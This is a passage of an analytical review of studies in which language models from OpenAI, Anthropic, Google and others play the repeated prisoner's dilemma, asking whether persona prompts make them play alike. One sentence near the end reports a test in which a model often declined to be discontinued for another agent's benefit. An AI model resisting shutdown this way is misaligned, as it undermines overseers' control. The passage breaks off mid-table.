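# Persona Prompts and Cooperation in Repeated Games: Do Models from Different Labs Come to Play Alike?

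## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what a persona prompt is

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player scores more by defecting, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists and biologists use the game as the simplest model of a situation where two parties would gain from working together but each has a reason to cheat. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the game against each other over many rounds, which led to a large literature on repeated play.

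More recently, researchers have had large language models play the game, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Because these models take instructions in ordinary words, an experimenter can put "You are selfish" above the rules and record how the moves change. It is hard to tell whether that sentence makes models from different developers play alike, partly because two players can differ a great deal and still get the same scores.

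### One round

Most experiments use the same points, which *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes as the most common in the literature. Each cell gives your points first and the other player's second.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

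If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns you more points either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The same is true for the other player, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each, though they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

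### Many rounds with no known end

Repetition changes the argument because defecting now can lose you points later. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, and that the other player uses Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects in every remaining round.

If you cooperate throughout, you expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). If you defect now, you get 5 once, and after that you can do no better than 1 per round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

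3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. Cheating gains you 2 points now and loses you 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5 you should expect exactly one later round, so the gain and the expected loss are equal.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments with people, derive the same threshold in a general form. They use Grim Trigger because no strategy punishes a defection harder, so when δ is below 0.5, no threat can sustain mutual cooperation between two players who care only about their own points. Papers on language models usually give the stopping probability, which is 1−δ. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. Only the 75%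 tournament, where δ is 0.25, is below the threshold.

Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants and looked at each person's opening move in their seventh repeated game. People cooperated 49% of the time where an equilibrium could support cooperation and 14% of the time where none could. A stricter condition is that Grim Trigger earns at least as much as Always Defect against an opponent equally likely to use either strategy, which with these payoffs requires δ of at least 0.6. Even in games that met this condition, people cooperated only 56% of the time.

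In theory, both cooperating and defecting can be sensible in a long game with an uncertain end, so models from different developers can play in different styles without any of them making a mistake.

### A known last round

Theory gives a much firmer answer when both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round 10, the players have no later rounds to influence, so they treat it as a one-shot game and defect. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that defection in every round is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from any point the game might reach.

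The assumptions are strong. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and must stay certain even after the other has cooperated for eight rounds. Slight doubt about any of this can make early cooperation reasonable. The Encyclopedia also notes that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

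So a model that cooperates in round 1 of 10 has not necessarily made a mistake. Round 10 is a clearer test because, as Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its opponent.

### Seven strategies, written as five probabilities

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move after any possible history, and such rules can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers often restrict themselves to rules that look back one round. They can then write a strategy as five probabilities of cooperating, the memory-one vector:

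(first round; after CC, after CD, after DC, after DD)

C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the player's own move comes first, so "after CD" means that the player cooperated and the other player defected.

| Strategy | Vector | How to play it |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate in every round |
| Always Defect | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect in every round |
| Tit-for-Tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move |
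| Generous Tit-for-Tat | (1; 1, q, 1, q) | Play Tit-for-Tat, but let a defection pass with probability q |
| Grim Trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), approximately | Cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat your last move if it earned 3 or 5, switch if it earned 0 or 1 |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | If you cooperate and the other player defects, defect once, then try cooperation again |

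Always Cooperate, Always Defect and the two versions of Tit-for-Tat depend at most on the other player's last move. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) calls such strategies reactive and gives Win-Stay Lose-Shift as an example of a strategy that is not reactive, because it also depends on the player's own last move. If the other player defects, a player using Win-Stay Lose-Shift defects next after having cooperated in that round, and cooperates next after having defected.

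Payne and Alloui-Cros set q at 10%, while a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives one third for these points. Two papers can therefore both report that a model plays Generous Tit-for-Tat while using rather different values of q.

The Forgiver strategy comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), which studies players who take turns and sometimes make the wrong move by accident. There, two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection within three rounds, while two Tit-for-Tat players keep punishing each other until another accident ends the cycle. Pal and colleagues use the name in the ordinary game, where players move simultaneously.

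Grim Trigger's vector is only an approximation, because the true strategy depends on whether the other player has ever defected, while the vector uses only the last round. If nobody makes a mistake, the two rules produce the same play. A player who has begun to defect always has D as its own last move, and both entries for that case are 0. But if a player accidentally cooperates during the punishment and the other player cooperates in the same round, the vector prescribes cooperation, since the last round was CC, whereas true Grim Trigger prescribes defection forever. An experimenter who describes only the last round to a model cannot tell which of the two rules it follows. When Pal and colleagues label a model's vector GRIM, the label therefore applies only to its reactions to one round.

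Retaliation means defecting in the round after the other player defected, and forgiveness means cooperating in that round. The vector has two entries for this situation, "after CD" and "after DD", and they can be opposite. Forgiver has 0 after CD and 1 after DD, so a single "forgiveness rate" for it would depend on how often each situation came up.

### Why a cooperation rate is not enough

The simplest way to compare models is by cooperation rate, the share of a player's moves that are cooperative, but it leaves out most of what the vector records. For example, a player could play ten rounds against each of three scripted opponents: one that always cooperates, one that defects only in round 5, and one that defects only in rounds 5 and 6. Applying the rules gives these numbers of cooperative moves.

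| Strategy | Opponent never defects | Opponent defects in round 5 | Opponent defects in rounds 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Forgiver | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Grim Trigger | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, all five strategies make the same moves, even Always Cooperate, which never punishes a defection, and Grim Trigger, which never stops punishing one. If the opponent defects once, Always Cooperate (10 cooperative moves), Tit-for-Tat (9) and Grim Trigger (5) can be distinguished, but Forgiver still ties with Tit-for-Tat, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift with Grim Trigger. A player using Win-Stay Lose-Shift defects in round 6, earns 5 points because the opponent has gone back to cooperating, counts that as a win and keeps defecting. Distinguishing the strategies within each tied pair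 requires a round of mutual defection.

Two friendly models can therefore cooperate in every round of every game they play against each other, and those games won't show how either would respond to a defection. A study that reports only such games will overstate how similar the models are. The cooperation rate also depends on the opponent. Against Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat cooperates in one round out of ten and Forgiver in five.

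### How a game reaches a language model

A language model queried through an API typically has no record of earlier requests, so each request must contain everything the model needs to consider. In practice, that means the rules of the game, some history of play and a prompt to choose a move.

Pal and colleagues wrote a very plain prompt. It describes an interaction with another agent over several rounds, a choice between L and R, and the points for each of the four outcomes. It then gives both players' moves and points in the previous round and asks for a single letter with no explanation. The words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" never appear, which lowers the chance that the model recalls a textbook passage. The researchers put each of the five situations to each model 50 times, so they could estimate the memory-one vector directly.

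Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models more detailed prompts, which included the stopping probability, up to 20 rounds of history with the current opponent, the letters C and D for the moves, and an instruction to give reasons before choosing. They also told every model to maximise its total score.

That last detail separates a baseline, which is play under the rules alone, from a stated goal, which is text that sets an aim without assigning a character. One example of a stated goal is "Think about fair outcomes", one of nine sentences that Pal and colleagues added to their prompt one at a time. "Maximise your score" is also a stated goal, though it may look neutral, so the play that Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded is not a baseline in this sense.

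A persona prompt assigns a character or disposition, in anything from a short sentence such as "You are selfish" to a full character sketch. In GPT-3.5 experiments summarised by Pal and colleagues, Phelps and Russell used personas including a ruthless equities trader and a community organiser who believes in collective action. Some prompts are borderline, such as "Be a saint", another of the nine.

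Developers' interfaces let experimenters put a persona in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole exchange, or in the user prompt, which holds the current message. Experimenters often use the system prompt, but they don't have to. Pal and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed at "Follow specified goals" and changed only the user prompt, so even their baseline nudged the model towards obeying whatever goal came next.

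### Why the same sentence might work differently

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust it using example answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with a fairly consistent manner. Each lab uses its own examples, raters and written guidelines, most of which it does not publish in full.

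"You are selfish" could plausibly affect models differently, because one lab may have rewarded fully playing an assigned role and another may have rewarded staying considerate in any role. Payne and Alloui-Cros chose models from rival companies partly to see whether differences in training data or fine-tuning would produce what they call strategic "fingerprints". Similarly, a strategic signature is a pattern of conditional play that recurs across conditions and distinguishes one model, or one developer's models, from others.

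Differences between labs' models may not be caused by post-training, because the models also differ in size, in the text they were first trained on, and sometimes in settings. For instance, Payne and Alloui-Cros set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.7 for the more advanced OpenAI model and left Google's at its default.

### What one shared instruction can do

Suppose several models receive the same persona or goal. Broadly, their play can change in three ways.

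**The models become alike.** Their baseline differences shrink or disappear. In Pal and colleagues' data, the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" came close to this. It eliminated cooperation in all five models, whatever had happened in the previous round.

**All the models shift but keep their differences.** If one model cooperates in 90% of rounds at baseline and another in 60%, a selfish persona might lower those rates to 50% and 20%, leaving the 30-point gap unchanged.

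The same instruction changes different models' behavior by different amounts, or in opposite directions. When Pal and colleagues added "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", the number of trials in which Claude cooperated after the other agent had exploited it rose from 0 to all 50, while Llama's fell from 13 to 4.

An experimenter who runs only the persona condition cannot tell these outcomes apart. If two models both cooperate in 95% of rounds under a cooperative persona, they have become alike only if they played differently without it. The comparison therefore has to start with how each lab's models play without a persona prompt.

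## How each lab's models play when given no persona

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), submitted in December 2023, is an early comparison of several developers' models. The researchers tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They described the rules in plain sentences, called the moves Option J and Option F, and told the models that the game would last ten rounds. Players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned 0. Each model played every other model, a copy of itself and three scripts. One script always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on.

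The models played very differently. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round against every opponent, even the script that always defected. Claude 2 defected in 80% or 90% of rounds against every opponent, including the script that always cooperated. The model text-davinci-003 defected more against the script that always cooperated (90% of rounds) than against the one that always defected (40%). GPT-4 always cooperated with the cooperative script and with a copy of itself, but when a script defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

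These results match Grim Trigger in every round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift would also have kept defecting after an opponent's single early defection, but against a constant defector it would have cooperated every second round, whereas GPT-4 defected in nine rounds out of ten. GPT-4 also cooperated with the cooperative script in round 10, even though defecting would have earned it 10 points instead of 8.

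### Choices that shape a baseline

Later studies use similar methods, but they differ in ways that can change the results a lot. The choice of opponent probably matters most. A scripted opponent follows the same rule against every model, and the experimenter can make it defect on purpose. Self-play is simpler, but two friendly copies may never show how they retaliate. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) add in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that, in self-play, an agent that responds to the stakes can make the same moves as one that follows a fixed rule. Cross-play is closer to how people might use these models, but each model's cooperation rate then depends on which other models the researchers included.

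In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek first play against four scripted strategies, and then pairs of agents with matched set-ups play each other, with 30 runs per condition. Pal and colleagues describe each possible previous round to their five models instead of having them play an opponent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has models write whole strategies before play begins.

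The prompt can state the number of rounds or leave the ending uncertain. If it states that there are ten, the researcher can see how a model plays in a round it knows is the last, but a model that defects throughout may just be applying backward induction. An uncertain ending rules out that explanation, but the researcher can then no longer test how the model plays in a known last round. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses games of thirty rounds, but the prompt says only that there is a good chance of another round.

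Even neutral labels such as J and F can bias the result. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew one of six letter pairs at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options, so that any tendency to pick one letter or the first option would average out.

Every model should also get the same wording, but this doesn't guarantee identical conditions, because some models reason at length before they answer and others answer at once. The wording can also suggest a solution to all of them. In the group game that Huynh and colleagues used, the prompt gave a group target and a fixed number of rounds, so a model could look cooperative just by dividing the target by the number of rounds.

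A memory-one vector consists of probabilities, so temperature affects it. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and its estimated probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Affonso set the temperature to 1.0 for every model, but in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments the temperature differed between labs.

| Experiment | Opponents | Ending | Names of the moves | Goal in the prompt |
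|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Other models, a copy, three scripts | Known, round 10 | J and F | None in the main runs |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | A changing mix of scripts and models | Uncertain, with a stated probability | C and D | Maximise total score |
| Affonso, mostly small models | Other models, a copy, scripts | Known, usually round 10 | Random neutral letters | None |
| Affonso, larger models | Scripts only | Known, usually round 10 | Random neutral letters | None |

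### Seven tournaments with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments. In six of them, the 24 players were two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The classic strategies included several from the previous section, a player that chose at random, and a "Bayesian" player that estimated which of four simple strategies it was facing and chose the best reply. In each phase, every player played every other, for a total of 276 matches, and then each strategy gained or lost copies according to its average points per move. The researchers squared each strategy's relative score before allotting copies, so small advantages grew quickly. Each tournament had five phases.

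Four of the tournaments covered every combination of two ending probabilities (10% and 25% after each round) and two generations of models. The older generation was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fifth tournament raised the ending probability to 75%, and a sixth returned it to 10% and repeatedly added a random player to the population. The seventh dropped most of the scripts and added Claude 3 Haiku, with four copies each of the three language models, the Bayesian player and the random player. Prompts were identical down to the token (the unit of text a model processes), and the models made 31,949 decisions in all. Their cooperation rates were as follows.

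| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | |
| Older models, 25% ending | 47.3% | 80.2% | |
| Newer models, 10% ending | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
| Newer models, 25% ending | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| Newer models, 75% ending | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
| Newer models, 10% ending, random player returns | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
| Three labs together, 10% ending | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

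OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven comparisons, but the gap varied widely. It was about 2 points with the newer models and a 10% chance of the game ending after each round, and over 90 points with a 75% chance.

The three-lab tournament gives the most useful comparison because Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Each outcome lists the model's own move first, as in the memory-one vector.

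| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The three models played almost identically after mutual cooperation but differed once either player had defected. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku cooperated at almost the same overall rate (95.7% and 95.8%), even though Claude was twice as likely to resume cooperating after exploiting the other player.

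Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns strategic fingerprints and describe them as persistent. The ordering did persist, with GPT-4o mini more forgiving after CD than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every tournament where the two met, but the values changed a lot. With a 10% ending probability and mostly scripted opponents, GPT-4o mini cooperated after CD 15.5% of the time. With the same ending probability and prompt but other language models as opponents, it did so 47.3% of the time. A memory-one vector estimated from live games therefore partly depends on the model's opponents, so one lab's "forgiveness rate" in one tournament shouldn't be compared with another lab's rate from a different tournament.

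### What happened at 75%

The two labs' models diverged sharply in the 75% tournament. The expected match length was only 1.33 rounds, too short for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation, and the prompt told the models to maximise their points. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from 2 players to 16. The remaining 8 were copies of Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, a script that opens by defecting. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase.

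Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a tenth of the written explanations that accompanied the moves. Where the two coders agreed, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations in this tournament mentioned how long the game would last, against 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated, it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such slips as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the move, which is reasonable but rests on a handful of examples.

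This result includes little data on GPT-4o mini, because the model died out after 194 decisions. Its 16.7% cooperation rate after CD appears to come from six decisions, five of which were retaliations.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and because each phase of an evolutionary tournament starts from the result of the one before, early luck affects later phases. The models were small ones that their developers have since replaced, and Claude appears in only one tournament. The prompt also gave every model a goal, so the study can't show how they play without one.

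### Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso's April 2026 study comes closer. It covers 25 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which made 826,990 decisions across 38 games, from prisoner's dilemmas to auctions. Affonso gave the models the rules, the number of rounds and the full history, then asked for a move. He used no persona, goal or system prompt.

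The study has two experiments. In one, 16 mostly small models played each other, their own copies and a set of scripts, with five trials planned for each combination of model, opponent and game. In the other, nine larger models played only the scripts, with one trial per combination.

Models from different labs behave similarly in coordination and competition games but very differently in cooperation games, where the cooperation rate ranges from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The ten games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about contributing to a common fund, a shared-resource game, a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. The table gives a selection of these rates, along with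 how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Experiment | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Larger | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Small | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
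| GPT-4.1 Mini | Small | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Small | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Small | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Larger | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | Larger | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Larger | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Small | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Small | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
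| Gemini 3 Pro | Larger | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Larger | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Small | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Small | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which no standard strategy does. Most of the other models reciprocated, anywhere from reliably to hardly at all.

Affonso classifies the models by type based on the last two columns. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator" close to Tit-for-Tat, and the Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders" close to Grim Trigger, because they cooperated after less than 3% of defections. I don't think the numbers support this classification.

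Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger both cooperate after 0% of defections by this measure. They differ in what they do after DC, when the player has defected and the opponent has cooperated, but the middle column combines those rounds with rounds that followed mutual cooperation. The gap between the types is also small for some models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179.

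### Change from one generation to the next

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, while Google's became more cooperative. Cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), and in its Nano line from 15.1% to 1.5%. In Google's Flash line, cooperation rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) to 56.8% (Gemini 3).

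The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-5.3 cooperated far less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 made up most of the difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates are rough, since each larger model played only 56 to 90 cooperation games. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 25.6% to 45.9%.

Affonso warns that a company that replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That figure is GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 Nano's. In the published results, GPT-4o mini defects in about 50% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in about 94%, which is a little less than twice as often.

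### The last round

Every prompt announced the number of rounds, so Affonso could compare play in the final round with play just before it. People in such experiments typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
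| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The clearest difference between labs in the study is in round 10, the last round. Three of the four larger Claude models cooperated about as often in that round as in the rounds before it, while both Gemini models stopped cooperating completely. The difference doesn't hold for every model, though. GPT-4.1 played the last round like the Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half.

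Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, noting that their written explanations still mention fairness in round 10, but concedes that they may not be applying backward induction here. A third possibility is that nobody had told them to care about points, in which case cooperating in round 10 breaks no instruction. The theoretical benchmark of zero is also imprecise, because the figures pool all ten games, and in the shared-resource game and the bar game, holding back can be a player's best move even at the end. The models all played the same games, though, so this can't easily explain why Claude and Gemini differ.

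### Is the developer the best predictor?

Affonso concludes that the developer is the "dominant predictor" of how cooperative a model is, ahead of size, reasoning ability and generation. The supplementary table he cites gives averages and ranges for each developer, but no analysis of variance. He says he ran no formal tests between developers because there were too few models.

In a rough check using the 25 published cooperation rates, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between them. With seven developers and 25 models, grouping at random would account for 25% on average, partly because three of the developers have only one model each and so fit perfectly. Grouping the models by which of the two experiments they took part in accounts for about 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split into two groups.

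Most of the developer effect comes from Anthropic. Without the six Claude models, the developer accounts for about 11% of the variance among the other 19, compared with an average of 28% if those models were grouped at random. The share is low because rates vary widely within OpenAI (1.5% to 53.7%) and Google (8.3% to 56.8%), so knowing that a model comes from either lab helps very little in predicting how it will play.

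Affonso's analysis of the models' written explanations supports the same conclusion. He turned the explanations into numerical vectors based on word use and tested whether models from one developer were closer to each other than to other developers' models. The Claude models were, but OpenAI's models were closer to other labs' models than to one another. On average, models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, but the ratio fell to 1.0 when he left Anthropic out.

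The Claude models' cooperation rates may differ partly because the models faced different opponents. The larger models cooperated about 30 points more than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the larger models played only against scripts, while Haiku also played against other language models, including habitual defectors. In the rounds Affonso used to measure reciprocity, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had just cooperated 72% of the time and Haiku's 50%. If both had met cooperation half the time and responded at their measured rates, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because scripts like Tit-for-Tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates.

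The comparison within the larger-model experiment still holds, since every model there played against scripts. All four Claude models cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds, and the next highest was Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2%. So Anthropic's larger models of that period seem to share a cooperative baseline. Among the 16 mostly small models, Haiku ranked fourth in cooperation, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

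Affonso attributes this to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, but acknowledges that his data cannot identify a cause. Comparing the same model at successive stages of training is a more direct test. *Coopshift* (2026) is designed to do this with 21 checkpoints from seven families of models whose developers publish the weights, each family at three stages: the raw text predictor, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Outsiders can't do the same for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the labs don't release the earlier stages.

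Affonso also registered conditions with personality prompts and alternative goals but did not run them at scale, so his study can't show whether a shared persona would narrow any of these gaps.

### The same models in different experiments

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both large studies. In their tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded cooperation rates of 87.6% for GPT-4o mini and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Affonso recorded 50.3% and 28.5%. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both studies, by about 2 points in the first and 22 in the second, but each model's own rate differed between the studies by more than 22 points. The studies used different games, opponents, endings, labels and goals, so the results don't show which of these caused the differences in cooperation.

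Results for Claude vary even more. Claude 2 defected nearly all the time, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after most of its opponents' defections, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after fewer than one in twenty. Some of this variation must come from differences between the experiments, but a description of how Claude plays based on any one of them would have been wrong about the other two models.

Differences between labs can also be very small. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini 3 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Across the three models, cooperation was 91.2% against opponents with a generous strategy and 17.7% against "extortionist" ones. Cooperation thus varied by more than 70 points with the opponent's strategy, but by only about 4 with the lab. Averaging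 over very kind and very unkind opponents tends to push any reciprocating model towards the middle, and the experiment also varied the opponent's reputation and displayed emotion, so it isn't a plain baseline. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the developer matters most.

### Models released since mid-2026

No repeated prisoner's dilemma baseline appears to have been published for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence comes from other games. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on one-off trades, such as whether to accept being discontinued so that another agent receives 10,000 extra credits. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted that trade less than half the time in most conditions.

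Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 with no persona and, in the basic version, no stated goal. Six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they may lose everything they have kept. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing can only reduce a player's payoff. When each model played with five scripted partners whose moves made any contribution a loss, none of the models gave the best reply, which was to contribute nothing.

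## Giving every model the same goal in one sentence

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of a stated goal by keeping the game fixed and adding one of nine sentences to the prompt. They recorded how play changed in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and published nearly all the counts. Some sentences made the five models play almost identically, while others made models that had played alike at baseline play differently.

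### Asking for a strategy instead of watching a game

Before letting the models play, the researchers asked each model for a single move 50 times in each of the five situations. The share of cooperative answers in a situation gives one entry of the memory-one vector. For example, GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 trials when the prompt said it had just exploited the other agent, so its "after DC" entry is 0.54. With five models, five situations and ten versions of the prompt, this part of the study required 12,500 answers.

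The researchers also ran live games in which each of the five models played every other model and a copy of itself, with a prompt saying that the interaction would last at least ten rounds. Both players cooperated in every round of all 15 games. The models played alike in these games, but their vectors show five different reactions to defection. Unlike the forgiveness rates in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the vectors don't depend on which opponents a model met. Once researchers have a vector, they can calculate how it would score against any other.

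Another weakness of the method is that the model reads that it defected last round although it never chose to, and it sees nothing from before that round. Pal and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating the baseline questions with two rounds of history. With one round, Claude always cooperated after exploiting the other agent. With two rounds, it cooperated in all 50 trials if the other agent had exploited it in the round before that, which made its own defection a retaliation, and in none of the 50 trials for each of the three other histories. It also never cooperated after mutual cooperation if the other agent had exploited it in the round before that. So Claude's one-round vector is a poor guide to how it would play with a longer history.

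The 50 trials are also less informative than they look. The researchers set the temperature to zero for four of the models and gave GPT-5 a fixed random seed and high reasoning effort. They report an interval of 0.93 to 1.00 for an entry of 50 out of 50. This interval only covers variation between answers to identical text, and it assumes independent trials, which is doubtful at settings chosen to make the answers nearly deterministic. The letter L always meant cooperation and always came first, so a preference for that letter or for the first option would count as cooperation.

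### Five baselines

With no added sentence, the models cooperated this many times out of 50. As before, each outcome gives the model's own move first.

| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
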